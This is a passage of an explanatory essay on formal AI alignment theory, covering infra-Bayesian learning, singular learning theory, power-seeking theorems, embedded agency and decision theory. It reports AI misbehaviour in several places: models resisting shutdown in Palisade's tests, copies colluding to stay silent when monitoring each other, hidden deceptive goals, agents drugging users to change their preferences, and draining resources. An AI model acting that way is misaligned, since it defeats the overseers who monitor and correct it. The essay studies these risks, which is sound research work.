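Ordinary theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can always get back to where it was, which is false in the real world. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of jumping off a cliff, and adds that other agents make the problem worse because they have memories. Someone who catches an AI lying, for instance, may never trust it again. Once such traps are possible, even approximating the best Bayesian policy is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes traps as a big open question that infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's main proposal for agents that cannot model their whole world, does not try to address.

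Some environments are nearly as bad even though every mistake is reversible. Kosoy imagines an agent that must type a password one digit at a time and start again after each failure. A random password of 20 binary digits takes only 20 bits to describe but has about a million possible values, so the agent needs about half a million attempts on average. This example rules out the bound she had hoped for, in which regret would grow only modestly with the complexity of the environment.

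For alignment, traps are probably the most important gap in the theory, because the outcome people most want to avoid is irreversible. Low average regret is only weak evidence that an agent will avoid such an outcome. An agent with a regret of 0.0001 per round over a million rounds may have made 100 mistakes that lost 1 point each, and these count as 100 small losses in the theory even if one was in reality a catastrophe. In the *Learning Theory* agenda of its Alignment Project, UK AISI raises a similar concern about practical training methods, noting that continued training during use gives only an average-case regret bound, so single errors could still occur. In some settings, a single error could do large-scale harm.

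### Worlds too large to model

Most guarantees in learning theory depend on the problem being realisable, which means that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers. But an agent can usually learn only from hypotheses it has the computing power to work with, and none of these can completely describe a world that contains the agent itself along with much else. Learning theory expresses this part of embedded agency most directly.

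Other agents cause problems even in small worlds. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while he simulates her, she enters an infinite loop. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. A strategy that learns to do well against every strategy in some class may not belong to that class, in which case two such learners cannot both have the correct hypothesis about each other. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein proposed a solution that gives agents "reflective oracles", idealised devices for answering questions about programs that can themselves use the device. But there are many such oracles, and Kosoy points out that the agents must all use the same one, as if somebody had designed the agents together.

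Newcomb's problem has the same structure. A predictor named Omega puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box that holds a thousand. Omega makes its prediction by simulating the agent, so the agent can't simulate Omega. Kosoy told Petillo she has shown that infra-Bayesian agents behave optimally in problems of this kind.

Learning theorists usually respond to non-realisability with agnostic guarantees, which assume nothing about the environment and compare the learner with the best policy in some fixed class. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) explain in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that this is not enough, because the agnostic version of a reinforcement learning problem usually requires an impractical amount of data. Even in simpler settings, the agnostic version can require far more computation than the realisable one.

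Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel as another response. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), she described it as a framework for dealing with non-realisability in reinforcement learning. Each hypothesis is an incomplete description of the world that specifies some regularities and leaves everything else open, so it corresponds to a set of probability distributions. In the simplest version this is a credal set, which is closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it includes every mixture of its members). The full theory uses infradistributions, which, according to nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* page, generalise credal sets much as credal sets generalise probability distributions. The agent picks the action with the highest worst-case expected utility across the distributions in the set.

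### A bet on a courier

Suppose an agent can buy two tickets each morning for £45 each. One pays £100 if a courier delivers a parcel on time that day, and the other pays £100 if the parcel is late. The agent knows the chance of an on-time delivery is between 40% and 80%, but it varies daily for reasons the agent cannot model. A single-prior agent that considers every value in this range equally likely will treat the chance as 60%, while the worst-case agent keeps the whole range.

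| Purchase | Expected profit at 60% | Lowest expected profit, 40% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £0 | £0 |
| On-time ticket | £15 | −£5 |
| Late ticket | −£5 | −£25 |
| Both tickets | £10 | £10 |

The single-prior agent buys only the on-time ticket, and the worst-case agent buys both. If the true chance of being on time is 60%, the worst-case agent makes an average of £5 a day less than the single-prior agent. If the chance falls to 40%, the worst-case agent still makes £10 a day, while the single-prior agent loses an average of £5. Worst-case reasoning doesn't always make an agent spend less, since here the worst-case agent spends twice as much as the single-prior agent.

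Now suppose the agent may buy at most one ticket. The worst-case agent does best by tossing a coin to decide which to buy, because its expected profit is then £5 whatever the chance of an on-time delivery. The coin protects it only if whether the delivery is on time cannot depend on how the coin lands. A single-prior agent never benefits from randomising in this way.

People sometimes behave like the worst-case agent. In the Ellsberg paradox, they will pay less for a bet on a ball from an urn with an unknown mixture of red and black balls than for the same bet on an urn that is half red, whichever colour wins. Kosoy shows that no choice of priors explains this. If one bet pays $100 on red and another pays $100 on black, their values under a single prior must add up to $100 for either urn. With a credal set, the total can be lower for the unknown urn. This is evidence about human psychology,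 but Kosoy's main reason to use credal sets is that she can prove things about agents that learn with them.

Now suppose the agent knows that the courier is either unreliable or reliable, but not which. An unreliable courier has a 40% to 80% chance of being on time, as before, and a reliable one has a 70% to 95% chance. If the agent knew the courier was reliable, it could count on an expected profit of at least £25 a day by buying on-time tickets. With a courier it knew was unreliable, it could count on only £10 a day, by buying both. These figures are the benchmarks for regret. The agent can start by optimistically assuming that the courier is reliable and buying on-time tickets. If parcels arrive on time on only 40% of days, it loses £5 a day on average until the evidence rules out a reliable courier, and then it switches to buying both.

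This regret is easier to keep low than the usual kind. Suppose the courier is unreliable but happens to be on time on 75% of days. Over 1,000 days, an agent that always buys both tickets makes £10,000, which matches the benchmark, so its regret is zero. Buying only on-time tickets would have made £30,000. Kosoy accepts this weaker notion of regret in order to assume less about the world. That seems a reasonable trade when the part the agent cannot model might be hostile. When that part is merely complicated, the agent may pass up a lot of value by guarding against an opponent that does not exist.

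### From bets to theorems

Kosoy proves regret bounds for agents that face this problem with many or infinitely many arms, a setting she calls "imprecise bandits" and later papers call "robust bandits". One of her examples is a system that sets the traffic lights in a town with three roads. Residents make a fixed number of leisure trips on average, but how they divide them between the beach and the cinema is unpredictable and may depend on the lights. The system can learn the total number of trips and then choose the settings that keep waiting times lowest under the worst division. Its regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Ordinary bandit theory does not apply because the drivers' behaviour neither stays fixed nor changes smoothly with the settings.

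In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak showed that the algorithm can run in a reasonable time in a special case, which the 2024 results had not shown. The arms are points in one ball and the outcomes are points in another, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that connect the chosen arm to the average outcome. An adversary then picks any outcomes that satisfy the true equations on average.

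The learner keeps track of which combinations of arm and outcome seem possible, and represents them as an ellipsoid. In the basic version of the algorithm, it picks the arm with the best worst case among these outcomes, plays it n times and averages the results to reduce the noise. If the average falls inside the ellipsoid, the learner has earned at least about as much as it expected, so its regret is small. If the average falls outside, the learner may have lost a lot in those n rounds, but it has also learned something and enlarges the ellipsoid. It can do this only about log n times, so the total regret over T rounds is roughly n log n + T/√n. With the best choice of n, this grows like T to the power of 2/3. An improved version moves on as soon as the results are surprising enough, without waiting for n rounds, which reduces the growth to the square root of T. Over a million rounds, ignoring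 constants and logarithmic factors, this reduces the regret from 10,000 to 1,000.

Kosoy and Pathak also show that small changes to this case make the problem NP-hard. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (the set of all ways to divide probability among a finite list of events), if the arms form a general polytope (a solid with flat faces), or if the equations are slightly more complicated. In these cases, even an agent that already knew the true hypothesis could not efficiently find the best arm. The paper also gives an example in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

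These hardness results may not matter much in practice. Kosoy told Petillo about similar theorems for neural networks, which show that no algorithm can efficiently learn from arbitrary data even when some network fits the data perfectly. Networks learn from real data anyway, presumably because the world has some helpful structure that nobody has yet described. She suspects this structure has to do with how things are made of parts. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's undated request for funding, lists a theory of this structure among her group's main projects. If the project succeeds, it might explain why deep learning works and allow the theory of agents to be applied to trained networks.

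Related results cover more general settings. Appel and Kosoy proved regret bounds in 2025 for a broader class of problems that includes reinforcement learning with finitely many states, although Kosoy and Pathak note that this work did not address computing time. Alireza Pour, Farnam Mansouri and Shai Ben-David studied a prediction problem in which each hypothesis gives a set of acceptable answers and the learner has to guess any one of them. Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2026) studies a closely related problem.

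None of these theorems is about trained networks, and Kosoy and Pathak's paper reports no experiments. But it seems possible to build a game in which a program plays the adversary within known limits, train a network to play it, and measure how regret grows with the number of rounds. A bad result would be evidence that the network does not learn in the way the theory recommends, though it could not refute the theorem. To be relevant to alignment, the game would also need something like a trap or another learning agent, and the theory is weaker for such games.

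When the group working on this requested funding, it consisted of Kosoy and Appel, had spent about $400,000 in the past year, and was trying to hire a third researcher. The request raised nothing. Kosoy told Petillo that she expected dangerous AI to be several decades away, which would leave more time for a theory to mature. The theory may also mature faster than she assumed, since Kosoy and Pathak credit OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, with the improvement from the 2/3 power to the square root. But an AI that can do this is also a reason to expect dangerous AI sooner.

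### What the agenda would capture

Kosoy argues that any aspect of agency people fail to understand is a danger, rather than linking each mathematical problem to a particular threat. In her view, an AI that lacks that aspect is probably too weak to protect humanity. If an AI has it, nobody will know why or how, so the AI is probably unaligned. This explains why she works on such abstract questions, but it makes every open question about agency a safety problem and gives no way to rank them. The argument is also less persuasive to someone who doesn't expect a single powerful AI to protect humanity.

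AIXI's utility depends only on what it observes, so an AIXI cleaning robot would gain as much from covering its camera with a picture of a clean floor as from cleaning the floor. People care about things they never observe, such as how many people suffer from malaria, and Kosoy wants a theory in which an agent's utility can depend on such things directly. Replacing them with their expected values given the agent's observations is not enough for her, because expected values average over many possible worlds and her guarantees are supposed to hold in each one. She also wants a way to tell which systems are agents. This would help researchers study agents that emerge by accident during training, a problem close to inner misalignment.

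Kosoy's most ambitious idea is Physicalist Superimitation, a method for learning a person's values. The AI would work out which computations the universe is running and which of them are agents, then use causal relationships to identify its user among them. It would infer the user's values from the user's reasoning as well as their behaviour. Kosoy intends this to remove the AI's incentive to manipulate people into having more convenient values. In her conversation with Petillo she called the approach "semi-formal", and the bandit theorems are still far from establishing that it would work.

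### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory is much closer to experiments. It starts from the fact that many different settings of a neural network's weights can produce the same behaviour, so the number of weights is a poor measure of the trained network's complexity. The local learning coefficient, λ, is a better one. It is defined using the region of settings near the trained weights whose loss (the error that training minimises) is at most ε higher than the trained network's. For small ε, the volume of this region is roughly proportional to ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor.

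If a model has two weights, a and b, both trained to zero, and its loss is a² + b², the region where the loss is below ε is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just a², then b has no effect, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to the square root of ε, and λ is 1/2. When ε falls by a factor of 100, the disc's area shrinks by a factor of 100 but the strip's by only 10. A lower coefficient means a simpler solution, in the sense that training did not have to set the weights as precisely. Researchers can estimate λ for a real network by sampling settings near the trained weights. If they pick each setting with probability proportional to e^(−tx), where x is its extra loss and t is a large number, the average extra loss will be about λ/t.

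The coefficient matters because it trades off against accuracy. Given n training examples, a Bayesian learner approximately favours the solution with the lowest value of nL + λ log n, where L is the average loss and λ is the coefficient. Suppose a crude rule has a loss of 0.501 and a coefficient of 10, while a more accurate rule has a loss of 0.500 and a coefficient of 40. With 100,000 examples, the accurate rule's better fit lowers its total by 100 relative to the crude rule, but its complexity raises it by about 345, so the learner favours the crude rule. With a million examples, the figures are 1,000 and about 414, so it favours the accurate one. The switch comes at just under 400,000 examples, and the model's behaviour could change abruptly there. Real networks are not trained by exact Bayesian inference, so researchers have to check whether the networks change in the same way.

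This is close to what Galison's story of the string theorists and geometers suggested looking for, a number that theorists can derive and experimenters can measure. But its definition makes no reference to the theorists' concerns, such as goals, plans or deception. If the crude rule were "be honest" and the accurate rule were "be honest unless nobody can check", the calculation would be the same. Developers might use a sudden change in λ to decide when to look for inner misalignment, but they would need another method to find out whether it was there. More optimistically, coefficients measured during training might predict abrupt changes in a model's capability or honesty, which AISI regards as an open question.

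### What a funder asks for

AISI hopes that learning theory will provide early signs of failure, proofs that some things are impossible, and new algorithms. It treats Kosoy's agenda and singular learning theory as parts of the same project. From singular learning theory it wants quantities that developers can monitor with little compute during a large training run. From work like Kosoy's it wants guarantees for agents that can run on the hardware used for the most advanced models, so that alignment proofs apply to real systems rather than idealised ones. In particular, it wants a class of hypotheses that favours simple explanations and in which an agent can plan optimally in reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak's efficient algorithm is a small step in this direction, but their hypotheses are far too simple to describe the world an advanced AI would act in.

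One item on AISI's list would connect the two traditions directly. AISI asks whether researchers can define a "deceptive-goal indicator" for reinforcement learning, a measurable statistic that correlates with a model having and actively concealing an objective that differs from the training objective. It also asks at what model scale the indicator would rise sharply, and whether researchers could forecast this from smaller models. AISI says it knows of no earlier work on this. Regret would not serve as the indicator, because a model that hides its objective can earn full reward throughout training. The local learning coefficient would not be enough on its own either. Researchers would also need models whose hidden objectives they already knew, to check that the statistic was detecting concealment and not just a change in complexity.

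## The case that formal translation loses the theorists' concerns

A statistic such as AISI's deceptive-goal indicator would help only if it measured what theorists mean by a hidden goal. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks attempts to recast alignment ideas for machine-learning (ML) researchers have mostly been a mistake. He argues in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026) that the two communities think in different concepts, and that alignment researchers wasted effort and sometimes confused themselves by adapting their concepts.

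In the older ML view, designers give an agent a goal by setting its reward function. Even giving an AI an instruction in ordinary language did not fit this picture, and neither did situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. ML researchers now use both ideas, and Ngo thinks this is because alignment concepts describe language models better. Before language models provided this evidence, he recalls, explaining an alignment concept in ML terms was slow and unrewarding. The objections seemed nitpicking, and people who accepted a concept rarely followed its consequences through, partly because those consequences would have affected their careers.

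Ngo includes his own paper, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, among the efforts he now values much less. He also regrets that the funder Open Philanthropy and others, himself included, pushed researchers to engage with ML concepts. He would rather have protected alignment ideas from exposure until they were developed enough to replace the older ones. Causal influence diagrams, though not the subject of his post, carry the same danger if the part of a concern that mattered does not fit on a graph.

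### The dispute over goal misgeneralisation

Ngo's main example of confusion is the term "goal misgeneralisation". In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues distinguish two ways a trained agent can fail in unfamiliar conditions. In a capability failure, the agent stops being competent, for example because a change of contrast has corrupted what it sees. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent remains competent but pursues the wrong goal. In their example, from the video game CoinRun, an agent that has learned to reach a coin at the right-hand end of each level still runs to the right when the experimenters move the coin.

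Ngo objects that "misgeneralise" implies a correct generalisation that the agent missed. He thinks the real difficulty with inner misalignment is that nobody has a well-defined concept of correct generalisation. The CoinRun training levels fit "get the coin" and "go right" equally well, and the only reason to prefer the first is that the designers wanted it.

An earlier post, *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, distinguishes two failures that the term conflates. Suppose developers reward an AI for making people happy. One AI learns a slightly wrong concept of happiness and, once it is powerful, locks people in cells and drugs them. Another AI wants things like energy and memory rather than human happiness, and the balance of these desires happens to produce kind behaviour in training. The second case resembles human evolution, since people who use condoms are not misapplying a concept of genetic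 fitness that they once tried to maximise. Treating both failures as one invites the reply that a smarter AI will know what people mean by happiness. It probably will, but it also has to care about what they mean. The post names Ngo's own paper as one that conflates the two failures.

Commenters defended the term. One pointed out that a programmer can say her software did the wrong thing without believing in any standard of rightness beyond her own plan for it. Another suggested "malgeneralisation", to make clear that the designers merely disliked the result. A third said the term refers to a "behavioural goal", one that accurately predicts what a system does, and deliberately leaves out inner goals, partly because ML researchers dislike philosophy. A contributor to the formal definition called the definition "flawed in many ways" but knew of no alternative without similarly large flaws.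 The contributor's objections were that an agent's inner goal may concern things outside the training environment, where the reward function does not apply, and that extending the reward function to new conditions is doubtful anyway.

The defenders are right about the word, because the CoinRun experiment makes sense as long as the designers wanted the coin. The concept is also testable, since the experiment could have come out the other way. But it captures the theorists' concerns less well. A definition based on behaviour doesn't separate an AI with a distorted concept of happiness from an AI with unrelated desires, though the two need different remedies. It also helps little with an AI that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

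### A theorem about taking resources

Ngo's other example is *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Demski and Garrabrant wrote *Embedded Agency*. The paper tries to formalize Steve Omohundro's argument that capable AI would adopt convergent instrumental goals such as acquiring resources.

Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one. Resources determine which actions are available, and actions can consume or produce resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the scores for each region's final state, and the agent chooses the feasible strategy with the highest total. It is *indifferent* to a region if every state of that region gets the same score. A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions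 in one region that gives back whatever resources it uses and at some point produces new ones.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider an agent whose strategy produces nothing in some region to which it is indifferent, and leaves enough resources free for a cheap lunch there. They prove that the agent can add the cheap lunch without lowering its utility. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) summarises the results as showing that the agent will not mind draining regions to which it is indifferent, and will strictly prefer to drain a region if it can gain more utility by using the resources elsewhere.

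For example, suppose an agent has one unit of energy and two steps in which to act. At the first step, it can use the unit to cover a meadow with solar panels, which return three units. At the second, its factory turns each unit of energy into a paperclip. If the agent is indifferent to the meadow, it builds the panels and makes three paperclips instead of one. If it values an untouched meadow as much as 1.5 paperclips, it still builds them, because 3 is more than 1 + 1.5. It leaves the meadow alone only if it values the meadow at more than two paperclips.

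Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer two arguments that AI would be harmless. Agents in the model trade only while trading gains them more than taking resources by force or other means, which counters the argument that capable agents would behave ethically for the sake of trade. A powerful agent also has an incentive to reshape the region people live in unless its utility function gives weight to the state of that region, and as with the meadow, some weight may not be enough. This counters the argument that resources are so abundant that an AI would leave humanity alone.

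The philosopher David Thorstad replies that this is far from showing that AI will disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To predict a catastrophe, theorists must show that an AI would care so little about people that it would permanently disempower them to gain power. In the meadow example, the outcome depends on how much the agent values the meadow, and the theorem takes that value as given.

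Ngo says Benson-Tilsen and Soares's paper does not seem to have been very useful, especially compared with MIRI's other research, though he doubts that it confused many people. *I was surprised that the instrumental convergence hypothesis had been proven* reports that its writer became slightly more worried about existential risk after reading the paper. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expected the theorems to seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The model's main benefit is probably that it identifies the premise on which the two sides disagree, namely what a capable AI would value. It gives experimenters almost nothing to test, because the agent doesn't learn and always finds the best strategy. The model also places the agent outside the regions it acts on, although Benson-Tilsen and Soares say they would ideally model the agent as continuous with its environment.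 Even theorists at MIRI therefore left out embedded agency when they wanted a theorem.

### What outsiders contribute

Ngo concedes that ML researchers are good at pushing alignment researchers to be more precise and to build on existing literature. He is also less confident about one of his examples, "out-of-context reasoning", in which a model uses facts that it learned in training but that its prompt doesn't mention. For example, a model might recognise a safety test that it had read about in its training data. Ngo accepts that putting this idea in ML terms seems to have helped Owain Evans and others do interesting experiments.

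Comments on *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* both support and challenge Ngo. The commenter leogao discussed weak-to-strong generalisation, in which researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. He understood that its originators had deliberately framed it in ML terms so that ML researchers could contribute, and he agreed that this had not worked out. But he called one of the alternatives Ngo praises, explaining models by the personas they adopt, a set of unfalsifiable "just so stories". Another commenter, however, guessed that the persona idea had guided some of Evans's experiments.

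Ngo also thinks that current concepts such as scheming are too vague for clear thinking. Another commenter replied that researchers already draw finer distinctions than Ngo suggests, and that it is unrealistic to delay experiments until researchers understand honesty scientifically.

Ngo's account relies on his own recollections, and the two concepts he says prevailed did so once language models made them hard to ignore. The account is good evidence that alignment researchers had useful ideas early, but weaker evidence for keeping such ideas from outsiders for a time, since that would also have kept bad ideas from the people most likely to refute them.

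### What a decision node hides

A causal influence diagram is closer to the theorists' own mathematics than a reward function is, but an analyst who draws one still has to supply much from outside the formalism. Demski and Garrabrant divide embedded agency into four overlapping problems, and each disappears under a standard assumption of these diagrams.

| Problem | What an embedded agent has to work out | Assumption that removes the problem |
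|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | What would happen if it acted differently | A fixed boundary between agent and environment |
| Embedded world-models | How to represent a world larger than itself | A given list of variables |
| Robust delegation | How to make a more capable successor serve its goals | A given utility |
| Subsystem alignment | How to keep its own parts from working against it | Unlimited reasoning |

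Their five-and-ten problem illustrates the first row. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. In an influence diagram, this is one decision node with an arrow to one utility node. Setting the decision to 10 gives a utility of 10 and setting it to 5 gives 5, so the agent should take the $10.

Now suppose the agent is a program that knows its own source code. The universe is another program, which pays out whatever amount the agent takes. The agent spends some time looking for a proof that "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y", for some x and y. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the agent searches for long enough, it will always take the $5, even though this rule looks sensible.

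The explanation uses Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent will then find a proof in which taking 5 looks better, and take the $5.
2. The universe pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
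4. P is therefore true if it is provable. The agent's own formal system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and the agent takes the $5.

The agent avoids the $10 because it has proved that taking it would yield nothing. The proof is valid only because the agent avoids the $10, and further thought does not correct the error.

Demski and Garrabrant consider several repairs. The agent could search for short proofs first and act on whichever it finds. It would then take the $10 here, but if the universe program were harder to predict, the shortest proof could again be a spurious one. The agent could be slightly uncertain about its own actions, since a cosmic ray might damage its circuits. But it might then avoid a good path because it expects to take that path only if it has malfunctioned. Or it could occasionally act at random and learn from the results. This often works, but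 the results of a random act can differ from those of a habit. For example, an interviewer who can read applicants' source code would never hire a habitual thief as a security guard, but an applicant might get away with one unpredictable theft.

People choose the larger of two notes without difficulty, and Demski and Garrabrant's example shows that theorists don't understand how. It is not a prediction that advanced AI will choose the smaller one. Someone outside the problem can easily intervene on the decision node. Demski and Garrabrant observe that anyone who can consider plugging in a different agent has already separated the agent from the world, "which is most of the work". An agent inside the world would need its own way to make that separation.

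This omission is often harmless when developers analyse a system they built, because they are outside it. It matters more when the environment contains copies or accurate predictions of the system. Changing the system's program would then change the copies or predictions too, and an ordinary intervention on one action does not represent that effect.

### Decision theories as operations on a graph

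Theorists at MIRI had used causal graphs for such cases but were dissatisfied with them. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) criticises ordinary causal counterfactuals and says graphs could plausibly capture some of the difficult cases, though it is "not yet obvious how to do so". *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) proposes that an agent intervene on a logical fact about how its decision function behaves, instead of on the physical fact of how its body behaves.

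MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, bring these ideas into one notation. A mechanised causal graph gives each variable an extra parent for the rule that sets it. The extra parent of the agent's decision D is the agent's decision rule R, and a predictor's rule can depend on R. If O is what the agent has observed and U is its utility, three well-known theories differ in what they maximise:

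- Causal decision theory maximises E[U | do(D = d), O], the expected utility of imposing an action.
- Evidential decision theory maximises E[U | D = d, O], the expected utility after learning that the agent takes the action.
- Functional decision theory maximises E[U | do(R = r)], the expected utility of imposing a rule, where every program that runs the same rule changes with it.

Functional decision theory is also "updateless", meaning the agent chooses a rule without conditioning on what it has observed. Combining updatelessness with the other two methods gives further theories.

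| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent | Prisoner's dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Takes both boxes | Takes both boxes | Defects |
| Evidential | Takes one box | Takes both boxes | Cooperates |
| Updateless causal | Takes one box | Takes one box | Defects |
| Updateless evidential | Takes one box | Takes one box | Cooperates |
| Functional | Takes one box | Takes one box | Cooperates |

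In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see whether the million dollars is there. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, puts it there only if the agent would leave the thousand behind on seeing the million. An agent that would take both boxes averages about $11,000, while one that would leave the thousand averages $990,010, even though it gives up a thousand dollars it could have taken.

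The last column is the most relevant to AI safety, because developers can copy models exactly. Some safety proposals rely on AI systems to monitor one another, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the systems might collude instead. Suppose two copies of a model check each other's work. Each scores 2 if both stay silent about problems and 1 if both report them. If only one reports, it scores 3 and the other scores 0. An agent that reasons causally will report, because reporting gains it a point whatever the other copy does. An agent that reasons evidentially or functionally will stay silent, because it expects its copy to do the same and 2 is better than 1. An overseer who drew an ordinary diagram and treated the other copy's choice as fixed would wrongly expect this second agent to report. Experimenters could test this by playing the game with real models and varying whether each is told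 that the other is a copy. Here, formalising a theorist's concern made it easier to test.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs borrow the node shapes of influence diagrams but are not influence diagrams, because they assign probabilities to the agent's decisions. They also note that functional decision theory requires knowing what would happen if a program behaved differently everywhere it ran. Nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could learn this from observation or experiment, and they think solving the problem would take something like a formal theory of logical causality. They suggest updateless evidential decision theory as a probable substitute, since it requires only statistics about how rules and outcomes go together. They leave the analysis of incentives under each theory to later work.

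The graphs therefore handle copies and predictors well, but not the five-and-ten problem. An analyst can intervene on R and get the right answer, $10, but only because the analyst has already separated the rule from the rest of the world. The other three problems of embedded agency are outside the paper's scope.

### The three problems left over

An ordinary diagram represents uncertainty about the values of known variables, but an embedded agent may not have the right variables. Demski and Garrabrant warn that when the true world is not among an agent's hypotheses, its beliefs may swing back and forth forever and it may fail to identify causal structure. Such an agent might have no reliable way to learn the graph an analyst would draw for it. Infra-Bayesianism is one response to the limits of such an agent's models.

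Even an agent that knew the exact laws of physics could not work out all their consequences. Standard probability theory requires certainty about everything that follows logically from what one knows, and no computable set of probabilities can meet this requirement for a rich enough mathematical theory. An agent can also face an "ontological crisis", in which it learns a better model of the world that doesn't contain the things it valued. A utility defined over tables and chairs, for instance, has nothing to apply to in a model made only of particles. In a causal influence diagram, the arrows into a utility node come from named variables, and the formalism has no rule for what happens when the agent replaces those variables. A similar mismatch between an AI's concepts and people's is central to ELK.

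Diagrams do better on robust delegation. Everitt and colleagues' direct-learning design assumes that the agent cannot alter the user's true preferences, but Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent giving people a drug that makes them want only the drug, because such people are easy to satisfy. An analyst can represent this possibility by drawing an arrow from the agent's actions to the user's preferences, and the graphical criterion will then show that an incentive to control them is possible. Causal graphs also suit one version of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once people optimise for the measure. For example, carrying an umbrella is correlated with rain, but carrying one does not make it rain.

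Another version of Goodhart's law is harder to draw in a diagram, because a measure may track the goal in ordinary conditions and stop tracking it under strong optimisation without any change in the arrows. Theorists have a different formal tool for this problem, called quantilisation. An agent considers actions drawn from a distribution that people trust and picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction f of them. If the measure's average error under the trusted distribution is at most c, the agent will overestimate the value of its choice by at most c/f on average. With an average error of 0.02 points, the limit is 2 points for an agent that picks from the top 1%, and 0.2 points for one that picks from the top 10%. But somebody has to supply the trusted distribution and estimate the error, and an agent that improves itself has no particular reason to keep the method.

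Neither tool settles what a successor's utility should be. Demski and Garrabrant compare a very capable AI with an adult trying to help a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler's picture of the world may not make sense, and the adult might be able to make the toddler seem to want almost anything by asking the right questions. They say people don't yet know what it would mean for such a successor not to be malicious.

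Influence diagrams leave out subsystem alignment because they are usually used to find the optimal policy, not to show how the agent finds it. An agent with unlimited reasoning could compare every policy directly, but a real agent has to split its task into parts and search for solutions it cannot design. A house-building agent might create a part whose only goal is to build stairs, and a search through a rich enough space might turn up a program that does some optimising of its own. If developers know about such a part, they can draw it as a second agent with its own decision and utility nodes, like the two systems in the diagram of debate. Theorists worry most about parts that emerge by accident and go unnoticed, which developers cannot draw.

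### Concerns lost and concerns set aside

If researchers can later add a missing concern to a formalism and still use its definitions, they have only set that concern aside. For example, they can include an AI's influence on its user's preferences by adding one arrow. They have also been able to include copies and predictors, although this took a new kind of graph. Adding arrows will not restore the choice in the five-and-ten problem, because the definition of an intervention depends on a boundary between agent and environment that an embedded agent lacks. Changes in an agent's concepts may be equally difficult to include, since a causal model has no meaning until someone has fixed its variables.

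AIXI is an encouraging example because its creator later used the language of the simplified theory to examine a concern it had set aside. Twenty years after Marcus Hutter's 2005 book on AIXI, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, tried to formalise the failures that people commonly attribute to AIXI as an embedded agent, and to prove that they occur. They concentrated on a variant that treats the agent's actions and observations as parts of one history. Demski and Garrabrant might not be satisfied by this kind of progress. They think that embedded agents must solve problems that are "different in kind" from AIXI's, so better approximations to AIXI would not be enough.

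A concern that could be recovered by extending a formalism can still be lost in practice if nobody extends it. Ngo says that most of the money and jobs in AI safety are in one part of the field, and that most of the people with important new concepts work outside it. If he is right, the people with the resources to extend a formalism may not know what it omits. Analysts can reduce this risk with little effort by listing what they supplied from outside the formalism, much as Everitt and colleagues listed the assumptions behind their designs against reward tampering.

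## The case that experiments do not need the formalism

An experimenter could conclude that the dispute over lost concerns hardly matters. A researcher who worries that an AI will resist shutdown can state the worry in a sentence, build a realistic setting in which an AI could resist, and observe what it does. If the result is ambiguous, the researcher can change the setting and run it again. On this view, formal definitions come late or repeat what everyone already understood. Physicists, for example, measured fast electrons without waiting for Abraham, Lorentz and Einstein to agree on what mass was.

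Few people argue outright that experiments do not need the formalism. The commenter who told Ngo that it was unrealistic to hold up experiments until researchers understood honesty comes close, but most people who seem to hold the view simply run experiments without formal definitions. Gerson Kroiz, Aditya Singh and colleagues (2026) give a good description of this approach in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*. After building more than 20 test environments, they recommend that the behaviour under study have several plausible causes and not follow from well-known habits of models. They also recommend clear instructions, a realistic setting and no hints that the model ought to misbehave. None of these principles requires a formal definition of a motive, though Kroiz and colleagues do not claim that such definitions are useless.

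One of their examples is a report by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, that leading models resisted being shut down. This looked like self-preservation, but nobody had told the models whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown took priority. When investigators told them that the shutdown took priority, the resistance vanished, even when the model was also told that it would be wiped and replaced. Changing the prompt was more informative here than any theorem about convergent instrumental goals.

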